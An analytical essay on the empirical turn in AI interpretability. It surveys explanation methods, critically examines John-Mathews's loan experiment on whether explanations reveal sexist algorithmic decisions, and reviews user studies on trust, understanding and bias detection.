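# The empirical turn in AI interpretability: its critics, and what counts as explaining a model

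## What is the empirical turn in AI interpretability?

AI interpretability is the study of why AI models produce the outputs they do. The empirical turn is a change in how researchers in this field judge explanations. They produce several, test them in an experiment and keep the one that does best, rather than defining a good explanation in advance. The name comes from *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021), which uses it for experiments on the people who receive the explanations. Other researchers experiment on the model itself by altering something inside it and checking whether the explanation predicted the result.

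The field exists because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. When a programmer writes "refuse the loan if the applicant has missed three payments", a colleague can find and read that line. A neural network instead consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of models, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A learned system, or model, is a program whose behaviour comes from this kind of training.

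Anyone who has a model's weights can print them all out and record every unit's activity, but they cannot point to a line of code that explains a given behavior. The numbers are unlabeled, a single unit often responds to several things that look unrelated to a human, and the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others.

### The kinds of explanation on offer

In an example from John-Mathews, an applicant asks a bank for a €1,500 loan over 26 months, and the bank's algorithm rejects the application. What could the bank tell the applicant?

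If the bank uses a transparent model, one simple enough that its rule serves as the explanation, it can share the rule. In one version of the example, the rule is a points table whose sum anyone can check. The applicant gets 43 points for the size of the loan, 9 for its length, 36 for the share of income that repayments would take, 42 for five years in work, 38 for owning a car and 33 for a limited record of earlier loans with the bank. The total is 201, and the bank lends only above 210.

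If the bank uses a neural network, it has no such table and needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced by a separate method after training. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed. The best-known scores, Shapley values, are calculated by revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging each input's changes over every possible order (720 orders for six inputs). The applicant sees a bar chart, with green bars for inputs that helped, red bars for inputs that hurt, and longer bars for inputs that mattered more.

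A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank would have accepted a loan application if the loan had run for less than twelve months. Such explanations are easy to act on, but they don't cover inputs that nobody thought to vary, and they may not sound like reasons. The network in this example would also have approved a request for more money, between €3,000 and €4,000. That is true of the model, but it would seem odd as an explanation to an applicant who wanted €1,500.

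Feature attribution and counterfactuals both treat the model as a box with inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by the computations that its internal parts carry out. Its simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the network's internal activity. An auditor could record what happens inside the loan network for thousands of applicants and train a probe to guess, from that activity alone, which of them are women. If the probe guesses well, the activity contains that information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it to decide on loans.

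A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity in a more readable form. A musician who hears a chord can name the three or four notes in it, out of the 88 on a piano; the sparse autoencoder attempts something similar with a list of numbers $h$ from inside the model. It has an encoder $E$, which turns $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$ of "features", and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds $h$ from them. In the standard version training minimises

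$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared term is large when the rebuilt activity differs from the original. The other term is large when $z$ contains many or large entries, so training pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope that each remaining feature has a meaning, such as the colour blue. But the formula has no term for meaning, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

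A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an example from a small model trained on computer code. In Python, quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The proposed circuit has a part that detects quotation marks, a part that separates single from double, and a part that copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text.

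### Why researchers gave up on one definition

The points table gives the whole rule, the counterfactual gives one change that would lead to a different outcome, and the circuit gives part of the model's internal mechanism. Which of these explanations makes a model interpretable?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" has no single meaning. Papers regularly called some kinds of model interpretable and others not, without defining the term. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, not that researchers shared an unwritten definition. He found that they wanted interpretability for at least five aims: trust in the model, clues about cause and effect in the world, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions.

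A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. One that shows a doctor similar past cases may inform the doctor without showing how the model works. If trust just means confidence that the model will be accurate, a record of accuracy should be enough and explanation adds nothing. Lipton illustrates the worry about new conditions with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as *lower* risk, which was correct on the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. On Lipton's account, all these aims arise because the model's test score leaves out something people care about.

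Even "transparency" has several meanings. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that every part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure provably settles on one solution. No one could work through a linear model (a weighted sum) with thousands of inputs in reasonable time, which is why Lipton denied that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. He argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should name its purpose and show evidence that it serves that purpose. He also warned, with what now looks like good reason, that explanations tuned to "placate subjective demands" may end up plausible but misleading, whether or not anyone intends it.

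Ten years on, researchers still use the field's basic terms in different ways. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to scientific knowledge, but they leave open whether these are good definitions. Barez and colleagues find that even "feature", "concept" and "mechanistic interpretability" have different meanings in different papers.

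In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", but conceded that explanation itself still lacked a formal definition. They observed that most research relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They did not think this foolish, since people are the right judges of what people understand. But it cannot settle comparisons, such as whether a model that relies on a few inputs is easier to understand than one that relies on a few typical examples. They suggested answering such questions by experiment, at three levels.

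The most demanding level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, tests explanations with real experts doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Ideally, the researcher also compares the result with how much human-written explanations help. Human-grounded tests are cheaper and use lay people on simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and score a formal stand-in for quality, such as how sparse a model is. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these tests most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, but also allowed them for immature methods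 and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that a paper's claim should match its test, so a paper that promises to help doctors needs to test its method with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to a doctor's task. More ambitiously, it proposes a grid with real-world tasks as rows, methods as columns, and a measured performance in each cell. Statistical techniques could then extract the hidden factors that make explanations work. The paper admits that filling the grid would be expensive, but researchers would be able to work out what interpretability consists of from the results.

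### The turn, and its second sense

John-Mathews saw this as the field's general direction. He defines the empirical turn as a shift towards treating interpretability as a "latent property that cannot be explicitly formalized" and that researchers can know only by its measurable effects on users. Psychologists similarly infer anxiety from answers to a questionnaire. On this view, the best explanation is the one that most reliably produces the desired effects on the intended users in the intended setting, such as understanding, trust, satisfaction, or knowing what to do next.

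He also called it the *liberal* turn, a name that fits his concern with self-regulation. Companies choose what effects explanations should have, and users' reactions determine which explanation is selected. He worried that this favours explanations that hide discrimination, and he supported the concern with a randomised experiment on loan refusals. He sketched an alternative in which regulation sets the definition and auditors apply it without consulting users' reactions.

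John-Mathews's definition covers only tests on people, which are the expert and lay-person levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. It leaves out the third, functionally-grounded level, which involves no people, yet much experimental work now happens there. In 2017, a functionally-grounded test scored a proxy for what people would find understandable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, used the same label for tests of how accurately an explanation reflects the model, a property usually called faithfulness. Faithfulness differs from understandability because people can understand and like a false explanation or be baffled by a true one.

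Researchers run such tests mainly by intervention, which means setting an internal part of the network to a chosen value to see what changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the company's model Claude answers "Austin". The researchers' explanation was that the model first activates features for Texas and then combines them with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. If so, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and when they made the swap, it did. A model that had only memorised the answer to the whole question should not respond this way.

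OpenAI tested its quotation-mark circuit with two experiments that didn't depend on users' opinions. The circuit still closed the quotation correctly after OpenAI removed the rest of the model, and the full model failed to do so when OpenAI deleted the circuit's few connections.

These results are better evidence about the model than a reader's satisfaction with an explanation, but each supports a limited claim. The Texas swap shows that an intermediate step affects the answer, but not that the researchers have found everything that does. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. OpenAI's circuit comes from a small model that the company trained with most of its weights forced to zero to make it easier to analyse. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behaviour by intervening is much weaker evidence than identifying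 the mechanism behind it.

In a wider sense, the empirical turn covers both tests on people and tests on the model. Later critics make complaints about tests on the model that are similar to John-Mathews's complaints about tests on people, including that theory is missing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that researchers built methods before deciding what the methods were for. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and largely exclude basic research on model internals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the objection to that research, where it remains unclear what it means to "explain" a network.

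Critics also complain that scoring explanations involves hidden value judgments. Someone has to decide whether an explanation should reassure a rejected applicant or help them contest the rejection, and which of a model's behaviours deserve explaining. The score does not record either decision.

The field has no agreed standard for when an explanation is satisfactory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible-looking explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing to explain.

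## What happens when explanations are chosen by how users react to them?

John-Mathews tested part of his worry about hidden discrimination by asking 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. For half of them, the algorithm took the applicant's sex into account.

He wanted to measure what he calls denunciatory power, which is how well an explanation reveals an unethical decision to the person who reads it. Counting complaints isn't enough, because people also complain about refusals that involve no discrimination. So he compared how people received a sexist decision with how they received a decision without sexism, given the same type of explanation. If $C_1$ is the share of people who complain about the sexist decision and $C_0$ is the share who complain about the other one, then the explanation's denunciatory power is

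$$D = C_1 - C_0 .$$

If $D$ is close to zero, people react in much the same way whether or not the decision was sexist, so the explanation is useless for alerting them to sexism.

### The experiment

The 800 people formed eight groups of 100. Four groups read the six details of the €1,500 loan application described earlier. The other four read the same list with one more line, "Gender: Female". Everyone read that the algorithm used the listed details and had refused the loan. In each set of four, one group got no explanation, one a points table, one a bar chart of Shapley values and one a counterfactual explanation.

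John-Mathews's *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), a short companion paper on the half without sexism, gives more detail on the set-up. He drew the participants from a French consumer panel, with quotas for sex and age, and dropped the 10% who failed questions about whether they had read the text. He trained two models on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. One, a logistic regression (a weighted sum, here with whole-number weights), supplied the points table. The Shapley values and the counterfactual explained the other, a neural network with two layers of ten units. The groups therefore differed in the model as well as in the explanation. To limit this problem, he picked an applicant for whom both models gave the same post-hoc explanation. The two models were also about equally accurate overall.

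In the sexist version, the points table had an extra line that gave men 39 points and women 37. The counterfactual explanation shown to applicants stayed the same. It covered only the amount and length of the loan and included nothing about what would have happened to a man.

John-Mathews measured negative reactions to the decision using people's fairness ratings, their trust, the share who made negative comments, and a "claim rate". When the decision was sexist, 55% of people made negative comments in each of the groups that got no explanation or saw Shapley values, compared with 38% of those who read the counterfactual. If the counterfactual had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 16 times in 1,000 (p = 0.016).

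The other measures differed in the same direction. Compared with people who saw Shapley values, those who read the counterfactual rated the sexist decision as slightly fairer (3.45 against 3.3), trusted it more (3.7 against 3.3) and had a lower claim rate (37% against 66%). The points table didn't differ significantly from no explanation on any of the four measures.

John-Mathews then supposed that a designer had noticed the problem and dropped the counterfactual. To see whether the points table and the Shapley values would alert everyone to sexism, he compared participants by sex and by education. In each cell below, the first figure is for the sexist decision and the second is for the non-sexist one.

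| Participants | Fairness rating | Negative comments | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.2 / 3.7 | 49% / 34% | 61% / 33% |
| Men | 3.5 / 3.7 | 56% / 46% | 60% / 49% |
| With higher education | 3.2 / 3.7 | 62% / 46% | 78% / 47% |
| Without higher education | 3.5 / 3.7 | 40% / 31% | 36% / 32% |

Men made more negative comments than women about both decisions, but the sexism made less difference to them (10 percentage points, against 15 for women). John-Mathews had expected women to be more sensitive to a sexist decision. People without higher education more often made what he calls external criticisms (43%, against 17% for those with it), whereas he counts a complaint about sexism as internal. He therefore suspected that education affects how people criticise a decision, and through that whether they denounce it, but he did not conclude that graduates care more about sexism.

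### The argument, and two remedies

John-Mathews's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies test explanations on users and prefer the ones that draw fewer negative reactions.
2. When a decision is unethical, an explanation that reveals this draws more negative reactions.
3. So, when decisions are unethical, companies that test this way will tend to discard the explanations that reveal it.

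In his experiment, a company that wanted as few negative comments as possible would have kept the counterfactual explanation, even if nobody there knew the algorithm was sexist or wanted to hide it. His argument differs from the better-known worry about fairwashing, in which a company deliberately picks an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair.

The first step is plausible for loans. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) distinguishes cases where everyone wants the same thing, such as engineers debugging their own model, from cases where the parties have opposing interests. The standard example is a bank and an applicant it refused, and the paper argues that the bank's incentives will shape any explanation it must give.

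The third step needs more care, because a low number of complaints is not the same thing as low denunciatory power. Suppose that a share $q$ of a bank's refusals are sexist. Then the overall complaint rate is

$$(1-q)\,C_0 + q\,C_1 = C_0 + qD .$$

A bank that minimises this has a reason to reduce $D$, as John-Mathews says, but the strength of that reason depends on $q$. If one refusal in twenty is sexist, an explanation with 20 points more denunciatory power adds only one point to the complaint rate. The bank might accept that if the explanation annoyed its other applicants less. John-Mathews compared the explanations using only the 400 people who faced a sexist decision, which amounts to setting $q$ to 1. His conclusion weakens as discrimination becomes rarer, and rare discrimination is also harder to find by other means.

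He offers two opposing remedies. The first is to have a regulator define interpretability, so that auditors don't need to consult users. His main reason is that an ethical principle should hold for everyone, but an explanation's denunciatory power depends on who reads it. If the people with the least education are also the least likely to spot discrimination, a system that relies on individual complaints will protect them least.

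The field has no agreed definition of interpretability, so a regulator would have to choose one. That may be less of a problem than it sounds, since an auditor looking for sex discrimination can work with a definition of sex discrimination without settling what interpretability means in general.

The second remedy is to keep testing explanations on users, but also test for denunciatory power. A designer would simulate an unethical decision, as John-Mathews did, and compare reactions with and without it. Because denunciatory power varies between readers, the designer would have to repeat the test on many kinds of people and check that they are about equally able to denounce the decision. John-Mathews presents this extra testing as necessary to avoid strong regulation.

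To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap like the one between 38% and 55%, a designer needs about 130 people in each group being compared. Testing a single explanation on ten kinds of people, with and without the simulated incident, would take about 2,600 participants. A large bank could afford that, but it seems to have little reason to find out which explanation causes it the most trouble unless someone requires it to.

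### How much the experiment supports

The experiment's most important limit is that John-Mathews generated counterfactuals only for the amount and length of the loan, because those are the things an applicant can change. Sex could not have appeared in the explanation, however the model used it. Because the experiment tested only a counterfactual explanation that leaves out the discriminatory input, it can't show that counterfactual explanations in general hide discrimination.

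Many researchers think that a good counterfactual explanation should give people something they can act on. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object to this in *Explanation Hacking*, using the example of a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of age. Saying "if you had been five to ten years younger, you would have received the loan" would tell the applicant the main reason and might give them grounds to contest it. It is also true that less debt and a higher income would have secured the loan. That explanation is more practical, but it leaves out age and makes the refusal look like the applicant's own responsibility.

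Designers can choose to include sex in a counterfactual. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, proposes that people who receive a bad decision should get two kinds of counterfactual. One shows which changes within their control would have led to a better result. The other shows whether changing traits that should be irrelevant, such as sex or race, would have made a difference. A bank that followed this proposal would have to tell a woman it had turned down whether the algorithm would have lent to an otherwise identical man.

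The explanation also depends on the choice of software. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. Nine produced an explanation, and only one of those involved changing the applicant's sex.

A second limit is that everyone in the sexist half, including the comparison group that got no explanation, read the line "Gender: Female" in the list of details that the algorithm used. This may be why 55% of the comparison group made negative comments, and why neither the points table nor the Shapley values pushed the figure noticeably higher. The clearest effect in the experiment is that the counterfactual *lowered* criticism among people who had read the same line. John-Mathews reasonably suggests that practical advice about the loan draws attention away from everything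 else. Because everyone had read that line, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an explanation can reveal discrimination to someone who didn't know that the algorithm considered sex.

He also didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any discrimination. A negative comment might be about sexism, about the refusal, or about banks that leave decisions to algorithms, so a fall in negative comments could mean that fewer people saw the sexism or that fewer people were annoyed. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) later looked at this more directly in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They checked participants' written answers for references to race or gender and found fewer mentions among people who had received extra detail that was accurate but irrelevant.

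The statistics are also weaker than they look. John-Mathews compared each of three explanations with no explanation on four measures, which makes twelve comparisons, and only one had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.016. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the twelve would have a p-value of 0.016 or lower about 18% of the time. The result also fails the Bonferroni correction, a common and rather strict safeguard that divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it here to about 0.004.

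The correction is probably too harsh, because the four measures overlap and John-Mathews had the most reason to suspect the counterfactual explanation. If this were the only problem, I would not discard the result, but it is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

The claim rates are harder to interpret. One comparison, between 37% and 20%, has a printed p-value of 0.3, but for two groups of 100 people it should be about 0.008. A p-value of 0.3 would fit groups of about 15, so the claim rates may come from a small subset of the participants. If they do come from full groups of 100, the mistake makes John-Mathews's evidence look weaker than it is, because the gap between 66% for Shapley values and 37% for the counterfactual would be much stronger evidence than anything he relied on.

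The points table for the sexist decision, in Appendix B of the preprint, also contains a mistake. The applicant gets 44 points for the amount, 9 for the length, 35 for the repayments, 41 for years in work, 37 for being a woman, 44 for the car and 33 for past loans. These add up to 243, well above the 210 that the bank requires, so the bank should have approved the loan. The preprint gives the total as 201, which belongs to the version of the table that leaves out sex.

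Even if the total were 201, being a man would have added only two points, and the bank would still have refused. Participants who checked this table would have found an arithmetic error but no sign that the applicant's sex decided the outcome. This could partly explain why the points table provoked no more criticism than giving no explanation did. Anyone using the claim rates or the points table should check both against the journal version.

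The differences between groups of readers are even less certain. John-Mathews found that sexism had a significant effect on women's comments but not on men's, and concluded that denunciatory power is stronger for women. That conclusion requires testing whether the two effects differ from each other. The effect was 15 points for women and 10 for men, and with about 100 people behind each percentage, the five-point difference has a standard error of about ten points. The gap in comments between education levels (16 points against 9) is similarly uncertain.

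Other studies give little sign of a general difference between the sexes. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), about 600 people judged four types of hiring algorithm. The type of algorithm strongly affected how fair they thought it was, but this effect did not vary significantly with gender (p = 0.17). *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports almost no correlation between being male and rating the decisions as fair (0.045). Neither study repeats John-Mathews's set-up, in which the script asked men to imagine a refusal as a woman, so they don't refute him. His more general point, that different readers get different things from the same explanation, could easily be true even if sex is a poor example of it.

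Measuring denunciatory power also requires comparing the two halves of the experiment, and it is unclear whether John-Mathews assigned people to them at random. In the companion paper, he describes the sexist half as a repeat of the study with "400 more people". If he recruited them later, something other than the sexism might have changed in between. The quotas reduce this risk but don't remove it. The comparison between 55% and 38% doesn't have this problem, since both groups belong to the same half.

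John-Mathews showed which explanation a company would choose if it wanted fewer negative comments, but he did not observe any company choosing one. Companies' actual practice at around that time looks rather different. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use went to the engineers who built the models. The audiences for the eight uses they describe in detail were engineers, loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. The organisations compared explanations by technical criteria such as faithfulness.

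A bank can't use applicants' complaints to select explanations that applicants never see. But one company in the interviews wanted explanations so that it could respond to customer complaints, and John-Mathews's argument would apply there. The interviews are also old, and companies may behave differently now.

### Is the problem testing, or the goal?

The best reply to John-Mathews is that his argument counts against choosing explanations to reduce complaints, but a company or regulator could test explanations for other things. One can make this reply and still agree with most of what he says about complaints.

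John-Mathews's companion paper supports the reply. He asked the 400 people in the half of the study without sexism to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the algorithm, knew how to change their application, and could predict the result of a different one. He then tested each ability with two questions that had right answers, scoring it from 0 to 2.

| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactual |
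|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, as people rated it | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding, as tested | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Changing the application, as people rated it | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Changing the application, as tested | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting other cases, as people rated it | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicting other cases, as tested | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

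Based on these results, a company that wanted people to understand its algorithm would not pick the counterfactual. People who read it were worse at predicting other cases than people who got no explanation (0.56 against 0.78), although they felt more able to do it. The points table does best on four of the six rows and nearly matches the best on another. The test suited the table, since a reader could look up several of the answers in it, but being able to look up answers is a real advantage of having the rule. In the sexist version, the rule includes a line that gives men and women different points.

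So user testing favours the explanation that leaves out sex if the goal is fewer complaints, and the one that includes it if the goal is understanding. The experiment on sexist decisions was itself a user test, and without it John-Mathews would have had no evidence that the counterfactual makes people complain less. He concedes this in his second remedy.

He could answer that this changes little in practice, because companies choose the goals and fewer complaints is the goal that pays. That seems right to me as far as

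 it goes, but it is an argument about who should set the goals, and it leaves user testing available to a regulator with different ones.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that user studies are necessary for checking whether people understand an explanation, but can't identify the inputs that a decision depended on. Whatever goal is chosen for the explanation, applicants' satisfaction or anger would not show whether the bank's algorithm treats women differently. To find that out, an auditor has to change the applicant's sex, leave everything else the same and run the model again.

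## Do explanations that people accept help them judge a model?

Researchers can test an explanation by asking people whether they trust the model or feel they understand it, or by giving them a task, such as finding a mistake, and seeing how well they do. Ratings of trust or understanding are easier to collect, because scoring a task requires knowing the right answer. A company could rely on these ratings if they predicted performance, but John-Mathews's loan experiment gave a reason to doubt that they do. People who read the counterfactual felt better able to predict other decisions but were worse at it.

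### Explanations with no content

In a psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

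Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with software. Thirty people with an IT background used a mock-up of a dieting app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

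| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading text with almost no information about it, compared with six who read real explanations. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

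The salad result is harder to interpret. A gap of four to none between two groups of ten would arise by chance about one time in eleven. One of the "empty" explanations also included the claim that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", which gave anyone who believed it a reason to choose the salad. The group without explanations never read that claim. It also isn't clear that choosing the salad was a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives cost too much.

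Poor explanations can also lower people's trust in a model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, with the help of an AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation, one that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI worked, than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

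Not every explanation makes people trust a model. Trust can go up or down with how the explanation looks while the model's accuracy stays the same, which is a problem for user ratings.

### Transparent models and their mistakes

People may judge a model better when the explanation is the model's actual rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 people in total. They held that user behaviour, rather than a modeller's intuition, should define what counts as interpretable, a view that comes close to summing up the empirical turn. They mainly measured what people did with a model, and only secondarily how people rated it.

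Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two facts about each apartment (its size and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

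In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in their model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though most people would have made better estimates on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

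The researchers had also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for how unusual this combination was, so its price was much too high. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels, gave the same result with 750 new participants, although the difference in confidence disappeared.

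Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the rule made its mistakes harder to catch because the numbers distracted people from the apartment. When they asked a new group to estimate all the prices before seeing the model, the disadvantage disappeared. In the last experiment, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the rule made people worse at correcting the price if they didn't get the warning, but made no significant difference if they did.

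This is a problem with how people used the transparent model, and a fairly simple change to the screen mostly fixed it. The weights that distracted participants had also helped the researchers find a flaw in the model. They read the weights, noticed how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and so knew which apartments the model would misprice.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. One tool shows how a type of transparent model works, and the other, SHAP, computes Shapley values for a black-box model. The task contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners in the data to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

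Four of the eleven noticed something wrong with age. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion earned credit. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

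Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct ones, but they were about as confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for deployment.

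The drop in confidence in the model shows that people's ratings can reflect the content of the charts. But researchers who asked only whether the explanation was reasonable would have missed the scrambling.

### Finding bias with a fairness tool

These experiments are old for the field, and they concerned apartment prices rather than discrimination. Two studies from 2026 came closer to John-Mathews's concern by testing tools meant to help ordinary people see bias.

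Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard called FairAware that shows how an algorithm that suggests job vacancies treats different groups. They generated 10,000 fictional candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language. The dashboard scores each group's treatment in four ways. It compares the group's rate of suggestions with the average and with that of the best-treated group, checks whether similar candidates get the same result, and counts how many results would change if the candidate belonged to a different group. The overall fairness score is a weighted sum of the four.

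Seventy people, half of them human-resources employees and half job seekers, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes. Their first task was to pick an attribute they cared about and name the group that the algorithm treated worst. Forty-two answered correctly, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 gave unclear answers, usually writing the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female").

The researchers also tested how well people understood the scores, using nine questions, most requiring written answers. The median result was 40% before people used the dashboard and 43% after. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their results (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 means the rankings match exactly). The ratings correlated more strongly with how familiar people already were with fairness measures (0.51), and were lower among people who found the task mentally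 demanding. Human-resources employees did no better than job seekers.

People's opinions of individual parts of the dashboard also didn't match how they used them. Seven people named a diagram of causes as the most helpful part, but only two of them had used it for the task it was built for. Five people said the diagram was hard to interpret but interpreted it correctly.

Neither people's sense of their own understanding nor their tested understanding predicted whether they found the worst-treated group. Those who succeeded spent longer on the task and were somewhat younger. Verheyden and colleagues say understanding did not predict success because the dashboard displays the worst scores prominently, so people can name the group without knowing what the scores mean. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but not to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, because someone who mistakes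 a high ratio between groups for a sign of bias, when it indicates equal treatment, will argue for the wrong thing.

The study had no comparison group that worked without the dashboard or with a simpler one. So it gives good evidence that how well people think they understand a model differs from how well they do, but much less evidence about how much the explanations helped.

### The parole study

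Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to decide whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group the bias hurt, and which inputs contributed to it. The order of these three conditions varied between people.

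The cases came from real criminal records in Florida, which the researchers altered so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending. They simulated the charts and the AI's advice, which was right exactly half the time. They measured fairness as the size of the gap between each participant's accuracy on men and on women, or on black and white candidates, regardless of which group it favoured.

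| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap between sexes (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap between races (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Agreement with the AI | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions significantly fairer than when they decided alone. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong. The researchers measured this bias by how often people agreed with the AI, and the small drop in agreement could easily be chance (p = 0.31). People who ignored the advice completely would have agreed with it half the time, so the advice's influence was modest to begin with. Participants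 also found the platform significantly less usable with the charts.

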